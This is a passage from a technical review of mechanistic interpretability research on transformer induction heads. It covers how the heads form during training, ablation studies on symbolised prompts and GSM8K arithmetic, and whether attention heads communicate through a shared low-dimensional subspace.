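If this explanation carries over to copying, the threshold of 740 isn't fixed. Zhong describes "critical thresholds in both diversity and training steps", but the two are hard to separate here because the time needed to learn the rule was already growing as the pool shrank from 1,000 to 750 segments, and the experiment stopped at 20,000 steps. A model trained on 700 segments might learn the rule at step 40,000 or never. The threshold probably also depends on model size and segment length.

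### Why the improvement is sudden

Transformers learn to copy abruptly, even though training changes their weights a little at a time. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) give the most direct evidence on why in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on short sequences containing two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same kind as one of the first two. The labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them didn't help.

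The models first plateaued at 50 per cent accuracy, guessing between the two labels in the prompt. Their accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues explain the shape of this curve with a toy model in which several parts multiply together. In the simplest version, each part is a single number, and the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2 .$$

Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate $bc\,(1 - abc)$, so $a$ hardly grows while $b$ and $c$ are small, and the same is true of the other two. If all three start at 0.1, the product $abc$ takes about 8.1 units of continuous time to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, then only 1.4 more to reach 0.73. But if $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the error shrinks exponentially from the start as $a$ improves.

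They then tested whether a real induction circuit behaves this way. Their method, called clamping, sets chosen activations to their ideal values throughout training, so the rest of the network learns as if that part were already finished. They applied it to a network with a single active head in the second layer.

| What they clamped | What the network still had to learn | Shape of the loss curve |
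|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | A plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Where the first-layer head attends | The rest of the circuit | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Matching | Close to exponential |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smooth and exponential |

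Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact to produce the sudden change: the first layer, which passes on the previous token; the second head's matching; and its copying of the label to the output. Their evidence is stronger than training curves that rise at the same time, because they intervened during training.

None of the five measures in the copying experiment tracks the third part, which is whether the second head's output raises the probability of the token it attends to. Yet this step can be the slowest to learn. Singh and colleagues found that copying took much longer to learn when they increased the number of labels, but matching did not, whereas matching took much longer when they increased the number of character classes, but copying did not. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, every token is used for both matching and copying, so a larger vocabulary would presumably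 slow down both.

Singh and colleagues also found that all the second-layer heads in their eight-head model became induction heads to some degree. Each could learn the task with the others switched off, but more slowly. The copying experiment's single head per layer is therefore enough to learn the rule, but probably slows learning. Deeper models also have more than one pair of layers in which an induction circuit could form. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trains three-layer models with one head per layer to study how the initial weights determine which induction circuit forms.

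### Which part forms first

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the order in which the parts form. They studied a simplified two-layer transformer that sees $N$ item-label pairs and must then label a query item. They proved that if all weights start at zero and the data is idealised, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. In their experiments, only three of these mattered in the end: one for the output, one for matching and one for attending to the previous token.

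They then analysed a model with just those three numbers and found that the output forms first, matching second, and attention to the previous token last. This order arises because untrained attention heads average over the context. The average of all the labels contains the right one, diluted by a factor of about $N$, which gives the output a weak but useful signal from the start. The signal for matching is weaker, proportional to $1/N^2$, because the untrained first layer also dilutes the trace of each item at its label by a factor of about $N$. Once the output and matching are in place, the first layer gets a strong signal and quickly learns to attend to the previous token.

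The total time therefore grows as $N^2$, so a context with twice as many pairs takes about four times as long to learn from. Experiments with the simplified model agreed with this. But the proof assumes perpendicular embeddings and a query that always refers to the last pair, so the exact law may not hold for ordinary text.

Reddy's work also has the output forming first, and shows what can happen without that head start. The prompts in that study contain 8 of 32 possible labels. Before the abrupt jump, the model slowly learns to guess among the labels in the prompt, which raises its accuracy from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 8. To explain the jump, Reddy wrote the loss as a function of three numbers, one for each attention layer and one for the output. With $M$ possible labels, $N$ of them in the prompt, and all three numbers at zero, the loss falls as the output number increases, with a slope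 of size

$$\frac{M - N}{M(2N + 1)} .$$

For $M = 32$ and $N = 8$, the slope is about 0.044. This gentle slope eventually leads to what Reddy calls a cliff, where the other two numbers grow rapidly. If every prompt contains all the labels, $M = N$ and the slope is zero. Reddy tested that case with eight labels on a minimal model of an induction head. Only two of six training runs learned the in-context rule, and the other four settled into a worse solution. The full network also learned the rule reliably only when some labels were missing from each prompt.

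So a partial solution can be a necessary step towards the full one, at least in some tasks. The weak learning in the copying experiment seems different, since predicting the most common token in the training data doesn't involve the prompt. The model may have briefly favoured tokens from the prompt at an intermediate stage, but the five measures would not have detected this.

### Why the first layer learns to look one step back

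None of this explains how training finds the right position for the first layer to attend to. Nichani, Damian and Lee proved a result about this for a simplified two-layer transformer in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024). In the simplest version of their task, each sequence comes from its own Markov chain, a random process in which each token depends only on the one before. The model has to estimate the chain's transition probabilities from the sequence itself.

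They showed that the gradient on the first layer's attention depends on how much the tokens at two positions reveal about each other. Their measure is the $\chi^2$-mutual information,

$$I_{\chi^2}(Y;Z) = \sum_{y,z} \frac{\left(P(y,z) - P(y)P(z)\right)^2}{P(y)P(z)},$$

which is zero when $Y$ and $Z$ are independent. In a Markov chain, an earlier token can influence the current one only through the tokens in between, and information can only get lost on the way. The previous token is therefore the most informative, and attention to it grows fastest. For example, take a chain with two symbols that repeats its last symbol 90 per cent of the time. By their formula, it contributes a signal of 0.64 for attending one position back, 0.51 for two and 0.41 for three.

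In this proof the first layer forms before the second, the opposite of the order that Muşat and colleagues found. The two results don't really conflict, because Nichani and colleagues set the order in their training procedure. They fix the output from the start, give the second layer a small amount of matching, and train the first layer on its own before the second. Their theorem therefore shows what the first layer learns, but not when it would learn it in ordinary training.

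They also proved that the trained model generalises out of distribution. Given a long enough sequence, it accurately estimates the transition probabilities of almost any chain on the same symbols, even one very unlike those in training, as long as no transition is too rare. This is analogous to changing the token frequencies in the copying experiment, but the theorem doesn't cover that experiment because its data are repeated segments, not Markov chains. The theorem also assumes a fixed vocabulary and pattern of dependence, so it doesn't show that a model can infer a new kind of rule.

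### The same change in language models

Induction heads also form abruptly in language models, but *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found no sign that a particular batch of text triggers this. It traced the heads back to the training samples that contributed most to them, which were spread evenly over training. The heads still developed when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples between steps 1,400 and 1,500, when the heads normally emerge. The researchers conclude that training builds the heads up steadily until they pass a threshold. This fits the toy model of Singh and colleagues, in which all the parts grow during the plateau even though the loss hardly moves. However, the masking covered only 100 steps, so it left most of the earlier training intact.

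The timing also depends on the data. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows three language models with about a billion parameters. In the two trained on the web corpus DCLM, the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens. In the third, trained on the Pile, it took about 6 billion. The small copying model took only about 6.4 million tokens, but all of its training sequences contained a repeat to copy.

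The same study separates the formation of induction heads from a second change, in which many heads start attending heavily to the start-of-text token. In two models trained on DCLM, this second change reached its halfway point only after 264 billion tokens in one and 419 billion in the other. It was sharp in the first model and gradual in the second.

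## Do large language models rely on induction heads when labels are replaced by arbitrary symbols?

Large language models contain many heads that attend like the second-layer head in the copying experiment. Song and colleagues disabled these heads in pretrained models to test whether the models need them for more than literal repetition. They used tasks with a hidden rule, some in both normal and symbolised versions.

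### Choosing the heads

They gave every head an induction score, as in the copying experiment, using 100 prompts that each consist of 25 random tokens followed by the same 25. They then treated the 50 highest-scoring heads as the model's induction heads. The ranking didn't use the test tasks, so the experimenters couldn't have picked heads because they mattered for symbols.

Llama2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so 50 heads are about 5 per cent of the total. A list of 50 probably includes some heads that do little induction. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used a similar score on Llama-3-8B, which also has 1,024 heads, and only about 3 per cent of them reached 0.3 on a scale that ends at 1.

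Song and colleagues zeroed the attention of these 50 heads and compared the effect with that of zeroing 50 random heads, drawn from the whole model with five different seeds. A random draw from 1,024 heads includes two or three of the top 50 on average, so the comparison is slightly conservative.

A bigger problem is that the random heads are spread over all layers, while induction heads cluster. For a related experiment, Song and colleagues listed up to ten induction heads per model. In Llama2-7B, nine of the ten are in layers 6 to 8, and in Falcon-7B all ten are in layer 5. Removing many heads from one or two layers might do more damage than removing the same number from across the network, whatever those heads do. A fairer control would take the random heads from the same layers as the induction heads.

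### The tasks

The first task, fuzzy copying, has no symbolised version. The prompt lists ten words in lower case and then repeats the first eight in capitals. One list runs from "bear snake fox" to "boy aquarium_fish motorcycle", and after "BOY" the model must continue with "AQUARIUM_FISH MOTORCYCLE". A head that matched only identical tokens would fail, because "BOY" and "boy" are different tokens. If the model gives them similar vectors, an induction head can still find the right place in the list, but another part of the network then has to capitalise the word.

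The second task is indirect object identification, in which the model has to work out who receives something. Here are the normal and symbolised versions of one prompt:

```
Then, Anna and Matthew went to the station. Anna gave a basketball to
Then, &^ and #$ went to the station. &^ gave a basketball to
```

The answers are "Matthew" and `#$`. Literal induction doesn't help at the last token, because the earlier "to" was followed by "the". Induction heads could still help indirectly, for instance by detecting at the second `&^` that this symbol has occurred before.

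The third task is to sort objects into categories, as in the lettuce prompt, but with 20 examples. The normal version uses the labels "sport", "plant" and "animal", and the symbolised version uses `$#`, `!%` and `&*`.

In the second and third tasks, the model chooses between the two names or among the three categories, so guessing would score 0.50 and 0.33. Zhong gives the accuracies of six models on 100 prompts per version, before any heads were removed:

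| Model | Normal, both tasks | Symbolised names | Symbolised categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Falcon2-11B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The two scores of 0.45 are weak evidence that those models inferred the rule at all. In Song and colleagues' full example prompt, 9 of the 20 objects are sports. If the test questions had the same mix, a model that always chose the most common label would also score 0.45.

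### Symbolised prompts suffer and normal ones don't

Removing the 50 induction heads hardly affected accuracy on normal prompts, but on symbolised prompts it reduced accuracy significantly more than removing 50 random heads did. Song and colleagues chart these results for a range of models but don't list the accuracies after removal.

They also tested fuzzy copying on Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data, in eight sizes from 36 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell in every model as they removed more induction heads, so the dependence isn't limited to one size. It is harder to tell from this test whether the dependence grows or shrinks with size, because removing 10 heads takes away a fifth of the 48 heads in each of the two smallest models, but 1 per cent of those in the largest. The number of heads also doesn't rise steadily with size, since the model with 410 million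 parameters has 384 and the one with a billion has 128.

Song and colleagues suggest that models rely on memorised facts for normal prompts, and combine these facts with induction heads when arbitrary symbols replace the labels. In *induction heads*, a blog post about the paper, Zhong (2025) calls this a "likely picture" and the study "far from complete".

This explanation is plausible for the category task. A model can choose between "sport", "plant" and "animal" for lettuce without any examples, but when arbitrary symbols replace those labels, it can learn which symbol stands for plants only from the examples.

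Memory explains the results for names less well. A model can't have memorised in training whether Anna or Matthew gets the basketball in a given prompt, so it has to get the answer from the prompt even in the normal version. The models still did this with their top 50 induction heads disabled, so other heads must be able to find the answer when the names are ordinary. To explain this, "memory" would have to include well-practised ways of handling names in a prompt, and using those is also in-context computation.

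This suggests a different explanation, based on redundancy. A model may have more ways to reach the answer when the labels are familiar words than when they are arbitrary symbols. Removing induction heads would then noticeably reduce performance only with the symbols, even if the model normally uses those heads in both cases.

Models may also favour the right answer by a larger margin on normal prompts. All six start with an accuracy of 1.00 on them, and accuracy on a multiple-choice question doesn't change until a wrong answer overtakes the right one. Suppose removing the heads cuts the odds of the right answer over a wrong one to a tenth. A model that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 drops to 100 to 1 and still answers correctly, while one that starts at 3 to 1 drops to 3 to 10 and gets the answer wrong. The comparison with random heads shows that induction heads matter more than average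 on symbolised prompts, but it can't show that they matter less on normal ones. We would need to know how the probabilities of the answers changed to show that.

It's also possible that some of the damage is to the model's ability to write out the label. If the tokeniser splits `$#` into two tokens, the model has to produce `#` after `$`, which is literal copying. A model could lose this ability and still infer the correct category for lettuce.

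### A second test with stricter controls

Crosbie and Shutova ran similar experiments on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304 heads. They removed the 1 or 3 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores and, for comparison, random heads from the same layers. They also replaced each head's output with its average over ordinary text instead of zero.

Their tasks use the arbitrary labels "Foo" and "Bar". In one, the model has to distinguish four-letter sequences that repeat a pair, such as X H X H, from random ones. In another, it has to distinguish a fruit followed by an animal ("grape shark") from a piece of furniture followed by a profession ("couch soldier"). No word in the test item appears in the same role in any example, so the model can't succeed by finding a test word such as "mango" earlier in the prompt and copying its label. The harder version of this word task has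 four categories of pairs and four labels.

These are the accuracies for Llama-3-8B, in per cent, with 10 examples in the prompt for the first two tasks and 20 for the third:

| Task | Full model | 3% induction heads removed | 3% with induction pattern blocked | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
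| Word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 71.4 |

Removing induction heads reduces performance much more than removing random heads from the same layers, so the clustering of induction heads in certain layers can't explain the whole effect. InternLM2-20B gave similar results, though some of its losses were smaller. On repeated letters, its score fell from 88.1 to 72.5 per cent without the induction heads and to 84.1 per cent without the random ones.

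The fourth column of the table shows what happened when Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked the attention pattern that defines induction heads, which is attention to tokens that came after a token similar to the current one. In the two-label word task, the score fell by 17 points, compared with 30 when they removed the heads completely. The other 13 points must come from something else the heads do, or from induction that the intervention didn't block.

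In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern reduced accuracy more than removing the heads did. On repeated letters, accuracy fell to 61.2 per cent with the pattern blocked and to 72.5 per cent with the heads removed. This is likely because a blocked head's attention weights still sum to 1, so the head attends to the wrong tokens and passes on misleading information.

Crosbie and Shutova also tested standard language tasks with ordinary labels. Their results conflict with a simple split between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. They measured the benefit of examples as the accuracy with ten examples minus the accuracy with none. One task asks whether a sentence is subjective, with "Yes" and "No" as labels. On this task, removing 1 per cent of Llama-3-8B's heads cut the benefit by 63.8 per cent if they were induction heads and 11.8 per cent if they were chosen at random. On film reviews labelled "Positive"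 or "Negative", removing induction heads cut the benefit by 113 per cent, so the model did worse with examples than it had done without any. Hate-speech detection was an exception, where removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

So removing induction heads can hurt a model even when the labels are ordinary words. Whether the model needs the examples seems to matter more. It doesn't need them in the normal category task, because it learned in training that lettuce is a plant. One could test this by swapping the ordinary labels, so that sports are called "plant" and plants are called "animal". Every word would be familiar, but the model would need the prompt to infer the rule. If it then depended on induction heads as much as it does with `!%`, the unfamiliarity of the symbols would not be the cause of that dependence.

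*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) tests models on prompts in which none of the examples has the right label for the test item, so copying any of their labels gives a wrong answer. On these prompts, suppressing induction heads in Llama 3 8B and Falcon 7B raised accuracy towards the level the models reach without examples. This fits the view that induction heads copy labels from the prompt whether or not those labels are right.

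Changing how a model is trained also avoids the side effects of removing heads. Bau Lab's *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* compares an ordinary model with two whose training left them 66 and 89 per cent worse at repeating random tokens. Among tasks that require extracting the answer from the prompt, both were also weaker on all but one of those with significant differences. Nothing was disabled in these models after training, so the link between copying and using the prompt isn't just an effect of damaging a finished network.

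### Arithmetic word problems

Song and colleagues also tested models on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. A typical problem gives the number of logs that pine, maple and walnut trees yield, and asks how many logs Jerry gets from cutting down some of each. The prompt contains ten problems with worked solutions, and the model has to write out its own steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning.

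GSM8K-rand, a symbolised version, uses templates made from 12 of the problems. Symbols such as `$@` replace names and items, and newly drawn numbers of one to three digits replace the originals. Much of the English remains. For example, in the printed version of the tree problem, `&*` is still "cutting up wood for his wood-burning stove".

The table gives the accuracy of two 70-billion-parameter models, each with 5,120 heads. In each pair, the first number is for induction heads and the second is for the same number of random heads.

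| Heads removed | Llama2-70B, GSM8K | Llama2-70B, GSM8K-rand | Llama3-70B, GSM8K | Llama3-70B, GSM8K-rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.41 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.21 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.80 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.95 / 0.97 |
| 150 | 0.21 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.61 / 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.09 / 0.53 | 0.29 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.88 | 0.40 / 0.97 |
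| 250 | 0.01 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.76 | 0.51 / 0.87 | 0.51 / 0.94 |

Each accuracy comes from 100 problems, so near 0.5 the margin of error is about ±0.10. That is far too small to explain the collapse of Llama2-70B, but it could easily explain why Llama3-70B seems to recover from 0.40 to 0.51 on the symbolised problems as it loses another 50 heads.

Llama2-7B's results add little evidence because the model is so weak at arithmetic. Removing 50 induction heads lowers its GSM8K score from 0.11 to 0.01, but removing 50 random heads also lowers it, to 0.07. On GSM8K-rand, the same removals lower its score from 0.29 to 0.08 and 0.16, respectively.

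In Llama2-70B, removing induction heads reduces accuracy on ordinary problems at least as much as on symbolised ones, so the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar prompts does not hold. With 250 heads removed, the model loses 98 per cent of its accuracy on GSM8K and 89 per cent on GSM8K-rand. Llama3-70B shows the contrast only at intermediate numbers of removed heads. It loses almost no accuracy on either set with up to 100 heads removed. At 150, its accuracy falls to 0.61 on symbolised problems but is still 0.86 on ordinary ones. At 250, the two are equal.

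In the first version of their paper (August 2024), Song and colleagues suggested that GSM8K problems may be out-of-distribution (OOD) because each one combines familiar steps in a new way. By that standard, almost any multi-step problem would count as OOD, and it would be hard to find a reasoning task that could contradict the claim.

Their simpler explanation, in the later version, is that a model solving a problem step by step has to copy intermediate results into later steps. This would apply equally whether the logs belong to Jerry or to `&*`. Small errors also accumulate over a long answer. If a solution has 100 tokens and the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it gets the whole solution right only 37 per cent of the time. A small loss of copying ability could therefore ruin a worked solution without affecting a one-word answer.

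The two sets of problems also differ in more than their symbols. Song and colleagues chose the 12 templates for the symbolised set from problems that Llama2-7B had answered correctly, so that accuracy would have more room to fall. The symbolised problems are therefore easier, which is why all three models score higher on them, and the difference between the two columns can't measure the effect of the symbols. A fair comparison would use the same 12 templates with ordinary names.

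Because there are only 12 templates, the examples may also show the model how to solve the test problem. Each prompt has ten worked examples made from the templates. If these used ten different templates, and the test problem was equally likely to use any of the 12, the prompt would contain a worked solution to the same problem, with different numbers and symbols, five times out of six. Song and colleagues don't state whether they excluded the test problem's template from the examples. If they didn't, a model could often follow the matching example line by line, and we would expect induction heads to be especially useful for that.

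The scoring also depends on format, because an answer counts only if the model prints it after the marker `####`, which it has to pick up from the examples. A model that can't copy well might reason correctly and still omit the marker. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) shows that format failures can be substantial, though its study of GSM8K did not select heads for induction. When Mishra used a poor measure of importance to remove 40 to 44 of the 336 heads in two small models, only 56 to 64 per cent of answers had a usable format. With a better measure and the same number of heads removed, the figure was above 97 per cent. Song and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't separate format failures from reasoning failures in their results.

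Mishra also found that disabling one randomly chosen early head in a model with 7 billion parameters lowered its GSM8K score by 45 points, while disabling two others made almost no difference. Mishra draws no conclusion from so few trials, but they suggest a weakness in the random control. Five random draws of 250 heads from 5,120 would all miss any given head 78 per cent of the time. If the list of induction heads happened to include one that the model needs for some other reason, accuracy could collapse, and comparing with the random draws would probably not identify the cause. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for Llama2-70B, whose steady decline suggests that many heads each contribute something. The sharper drop in Llama3-70B, from 0.95 to 0.61 between 100 and 150 heads, is harder to interpret.

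### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the symbolised-prompt or GSM8K-rand experiments on models released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest tests use other tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial token sequences, while one with 3 billion did badly but stayed above chance.

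*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses stricter controls than earlier work. It chooses random heads for comparison only from outside the top 300 by induction score, and tries replacing head outputs with both zeros and averages. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that removing induction heads makes models worse at learning from examples, but removing function vector heads, whose output encodes the task the examples show, does more harm.

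Removing 100 induction heads reduced Llama2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K by almost two thirds but had no measurable effect on Llama3-70B's, even though the two models have the same number of layers and heads. Older findings may therefore not carry over to newer models.

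## Do early and late attention heads communicate through one shared subspace?

The small copying model has one previous-token head and one induction head, so there is only one connection to find. Larger models have many of each. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 heads, Song and colleagues list ten of each. They propose that all pairs communicate through the same directions in the residual stream, rather than each pair using its own. They call this the common bridge representation hypothesis.

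### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that, in a task that requires composition, the relevant earlier heads write their intermediate results into one low-dimensional subspace, and the relevant later heads look for matches there. In the ideal case, some subspace $\mathcal{V}$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{V} = \operatorname{span}(W_{OV,j}) = \operatorname{span}(W_{QK,k}^\top)$$

for every relevant earlier head $j$ and later head $k$. The span of a matrix is the set of all vectors it can output, so $\operatorname{span}(W_{OV,j})$ contains everything head $j$ can write. The second span has a transpose because the score $x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s$ is the dot product of $x_s$ with $W_{QK}^\top x_t$. It therefore contains every direction that head $k$ can look for at the position it attends to.

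This extends the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions or subspaces. The vector for "apple", for instance, might be a sum of a "fruit" part, a "dessert" part and others. That idea concerns what a vector contains, not which heads put it there or use it. The bridge hypothesis adds that many writers and many readers use the same subspace. (The "identity bridge" in research on facts stored in a model's weights is a different idea.)

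Heads can share a subspace in this way only if they pass on the same kind of information. If one head wrote the previous token into $\mathcal{V}$ and another wrote the token two places back using the same encoding, an induction head matching on B would match both the position directly after B and the next one, with no way to distinguish them. A circuit that matches several tokens of context therefore needs a distinguishable encoding for each distance. The hypothesis allows for this because it proposes a subspace for each task rather than one for the whole model.

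### What the idealised model predicts

Song and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a model in which all heads of one kind have the same matrix, apart from noise:

$$W_{OV,j} = V U^\top + \text{noise}, \qquad W_{QK,k} = U V^\top + \text{noise}.$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are $d \times r$ matrices whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The earlier head reduces a token's embedding to $r$ numbers with $U^\top$, and $V$ writes those numbers into the bridge subspace. Since $V^\top V$ is the identity, the product without the noise is

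$$W_{QK,k}\, W_{OV,j} = U V^\top V U^\top = U U^\top .$$

The score for comparing B with a trace of D is then $(U^\top e_B) \cdot (U^\top e_D)$. A token still matches traces of itself, as it did with $\lambda I$ in the small model, but the comparison uses only $r$ numbers per token.

The product should also have a strong diagonal. The diagonal entries of $UU^\top$ sum to $r$, so their average is $r/d$. The squares of all $d^2$ entries also sum to $r$, so a typical entry has size $\sqrt{r}/d$. With GPT-2's width of 768 and $r = 50$, these values are 0.065 and 0.009. Their ratio, $\sqrt{r}$ or about 7, is roughly the diagonal score the model predicts.

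Finally, heads of the same kind are interchangeable because neither $U$ nor $V$ depends on $j$ or $k$. This requires the heads to share an encoding within the subspace as well as the subspace itself. Suppose one pair of heads uses its own rotation $Q$, so that $W_{OV} = VQU^\top$ and $W_{QK} = UQ^\top V^\top$. Their spans are still $\mathcal{V}$ and their product is still $UU^\top$, but an induction head without the rotation would decode the first head's output incorrectly.

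### Swapping matrices between heads

Song and colleagues tested interchangeability in ten models with up to 9 billion parameters. They started from the top-scoring previous-token and induction heads, kept those that formed a pair with a diagonal score of at least 2.3, and allowed at most ten of each kind per model. They report averages of nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads per model, but their list of heads gives 7.0 and 8.9, so they seem to have swapped the two averages in the text.

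They then shuffled the $W_{QK}$ matrices among a model's induction heads, leaving the rest of each head in place. For comparison, they replaced each of these matrices with one from a random head outside the list. They repeated both interventions on the $W_{OV}$ matrices of the previous-token heads. The test prompts contained the same segment of random tokens three times, and they measured the probability of the right tokens in the third copy. Shuffling within the list changed this probability only mildly, while using matrices from outside the list reduced it significantly. Song and colleagues report similar results for fuzzy copying, indirect object identification and the category task.

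If induction heads still work after their QK matrices are swapped, that fits the shared-subspace hypothesis, but private channels could produce the same result. Suppose previous-token heads P1 and P2 write to two separate subspaces, and induction heads I1 and I2 each read one of them. After we swap the QK matrices of I1 and I2, I1 reads what P2 wrote and I2 reads what P1 wrote. Both still attend to the right token, because every later head can read everything in the residual stream. The swap does damage only if it moves a QK matrix to a layer before the previous-token head it reads from.

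A sharper test would give both induction heads the QK matrix of I1 and both previous-token heads the OV matrix of P2. The model should still copy if the heads share a subspace and code, but not if each pair has a private channel, because both induction heads would then read from one subspace while both previous-token heads wrote to the other.

Better evidence for sharing comes from comparing all pairs of the top ten previous-token and top ten induction heads. Song and colleagues found that these pairs had higher diagonal and subspace matching scores than random pairs. (The chance level of the matching score is a smaller problem here than in the 64-dimensional copying model. For ten-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2, it would be about 0.23.)

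Comparing pairs by layer order would be an even stronger test. In the GPT-2 lists, the previous-token head comes in an earlier layer than the induction head in only 55 of the 100 possible pairs. The other 45 pairs can't communicate, so a private channel between them would have been no use in training. If they match as well as the 55, a common subspace would be the natural explanation. The published histograms don't separate the two groups.

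### Keeping or removing the subspace

In the second experiment, Song and colleagues estimated $\mathcal{V}$ and tested whether copying depends on it. To estimate it, they stacked the QK matrices of a model's listed induction heads and took the $r$ directions that these heads together read most strongly. They used $r = 50$ for GPT-2 and about one twentieth of the model's width for the others (200 for Llama2-7B).

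They then edited the 25 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores, which is 36 heads in GPT-2 and 256 in Llama2-7B. With $V$ now standing for the estimated directions, the two edits were

$$W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK} V V^\top \quad \text{(keep)}, \qquad W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}(I - V V^\top) \quad \text{(remove)}.$$

After the first edit, the heads compute attention scores using only the part of each attended position's representation that lies inside the subspace, and after the second, only the part outside it. Copying accuracy fell slightly with the first edit and heavily with the second.

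The first result is more informative than the second, because removing the directions that induction heads read most strongly would probably harm copying whether or not the heads shared them. It is surprising that the model still copies well when a quarter of all heads lose about 95 per cent of the dimensions they use to choose positions. The information that guides copying must therefore be low-dimensional.

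It is less clear that the heads share a single channel. The researchers estimated the subspace from the induction heads themselves, so it contains those heads' strongest directions by construction. GPT-2's 50-dimensional subspace could instead hold ten separate five-dimensional channels, each used by different heads, and keeping or removing all ten together could have the same effects. In Llama2-7B, each head can read at most 128 dimensions, so the 200-dimensional subspace must combine directions from several heads. It therefore can't match the span of each individual head, which the equation requires. A better test would estimate the subspace from half of the induction heads and edit only the other half.

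Sheng and Fu (2026) similarly argue in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that a circuit, a set of components that preserves a behaviour when the others are disabled, need not be unique. They extracted circuits from transformers trained to predict steps in proofs. Two circuits seemed to share most of their attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

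In some models, part of the sharing is built into the architecture. Mistral-7B's query heads come in groups of four that share one key matrix, and its six listed induction heads fall into two of these groups. In Falcon-7B, all heads in a layer share a key matrix. Its ten listed induction heads are all in layer 5, so they match tokens in the same subspace regardless of training. Falcon-7B also can't show whether many previous-token heads write to a shared subspace, because only one passed the screening. GPT-2 and Llama2-7B are better evidence, because each of their heads has its own key matrix.

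### Narrower channels in GPT-2

Evidence from other circuits supports the idea that heads communicate through small subspaces. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied connections between heads in GPT-2 whose roles were already known. They used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. This let them measure how strongly each component connects to a later head.

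In indirect object identification, the task with two names, a mover head copies a name to the output, and inhibition heads help by reducing its attention to the repeated name. In one inhibition head, a single component connected to the mover head far more strongly than the other 63, at five standard deviations above the average. Removing the strongest component of one inhibition head usually cut the mover head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 per cent.

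Merullo and colleagues could also make the mover head attend to the other name by replacing an inhibition head's output with a multiple of that one direction. The direction encoded a position, first or second name, regardless of which names were in the sentence. They also found a two-dimensional channel from a head that detects repeated tokens to the inhibition heads.

But they found no such dominant component between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5 (the first number is the layer). Both heads are on Song and colleagues' list for GPT-2, so the bridge hypothesis covers this connection. The results are compatible if this channel has more dimensions. A choice between two names needs only one dimension, but a trace that can identify any of 50,257 tokens needs many more. If the trace uses 50 dimensions about equally, as in the idealised model, no single component will stand out.

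The inhibition heads appear less interchangeable. When a prompt lists more than two objects, changing one head's component can make the mover head select mainly the first or last object. To select the objects in between, Merullo and colleagues had to vary the components of three heads together. This suggests that each head contributes something different to a shared three-dimensional space. If all three wrote the same information in the same code, their components would lie along one line, and using all three would add nothing.

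That space also has limited capacity. In one task, the prompt lists objects and then repeats all but one, and the model has to name the missing one. With three objects, setting the three components according to the correct answer's position in the list raised GPT-2's accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent. With around nine or ten objects, the regions of the space that select each object became small and began to break up.

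In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco (2024) likewise found that the signals between GPT-2's heads in the name task very often involve only a few singular vectors of the heads' matrices. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines this method to identify the signals that make a head attend from one particular token to another. Neither method assumes that different heads use the same signals.

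*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) first identified subspaces by their causal effect on the model's answers, and only then measured how strongly each head's weights read from them. This order avoids the circularity of estimating a subspace from the heads that supposedly read it. The heads that read strongly from these subspaces were mainly in later layers. The same procedure could test the bridge subspace for copying.

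### Do heads of the same kind overlap?

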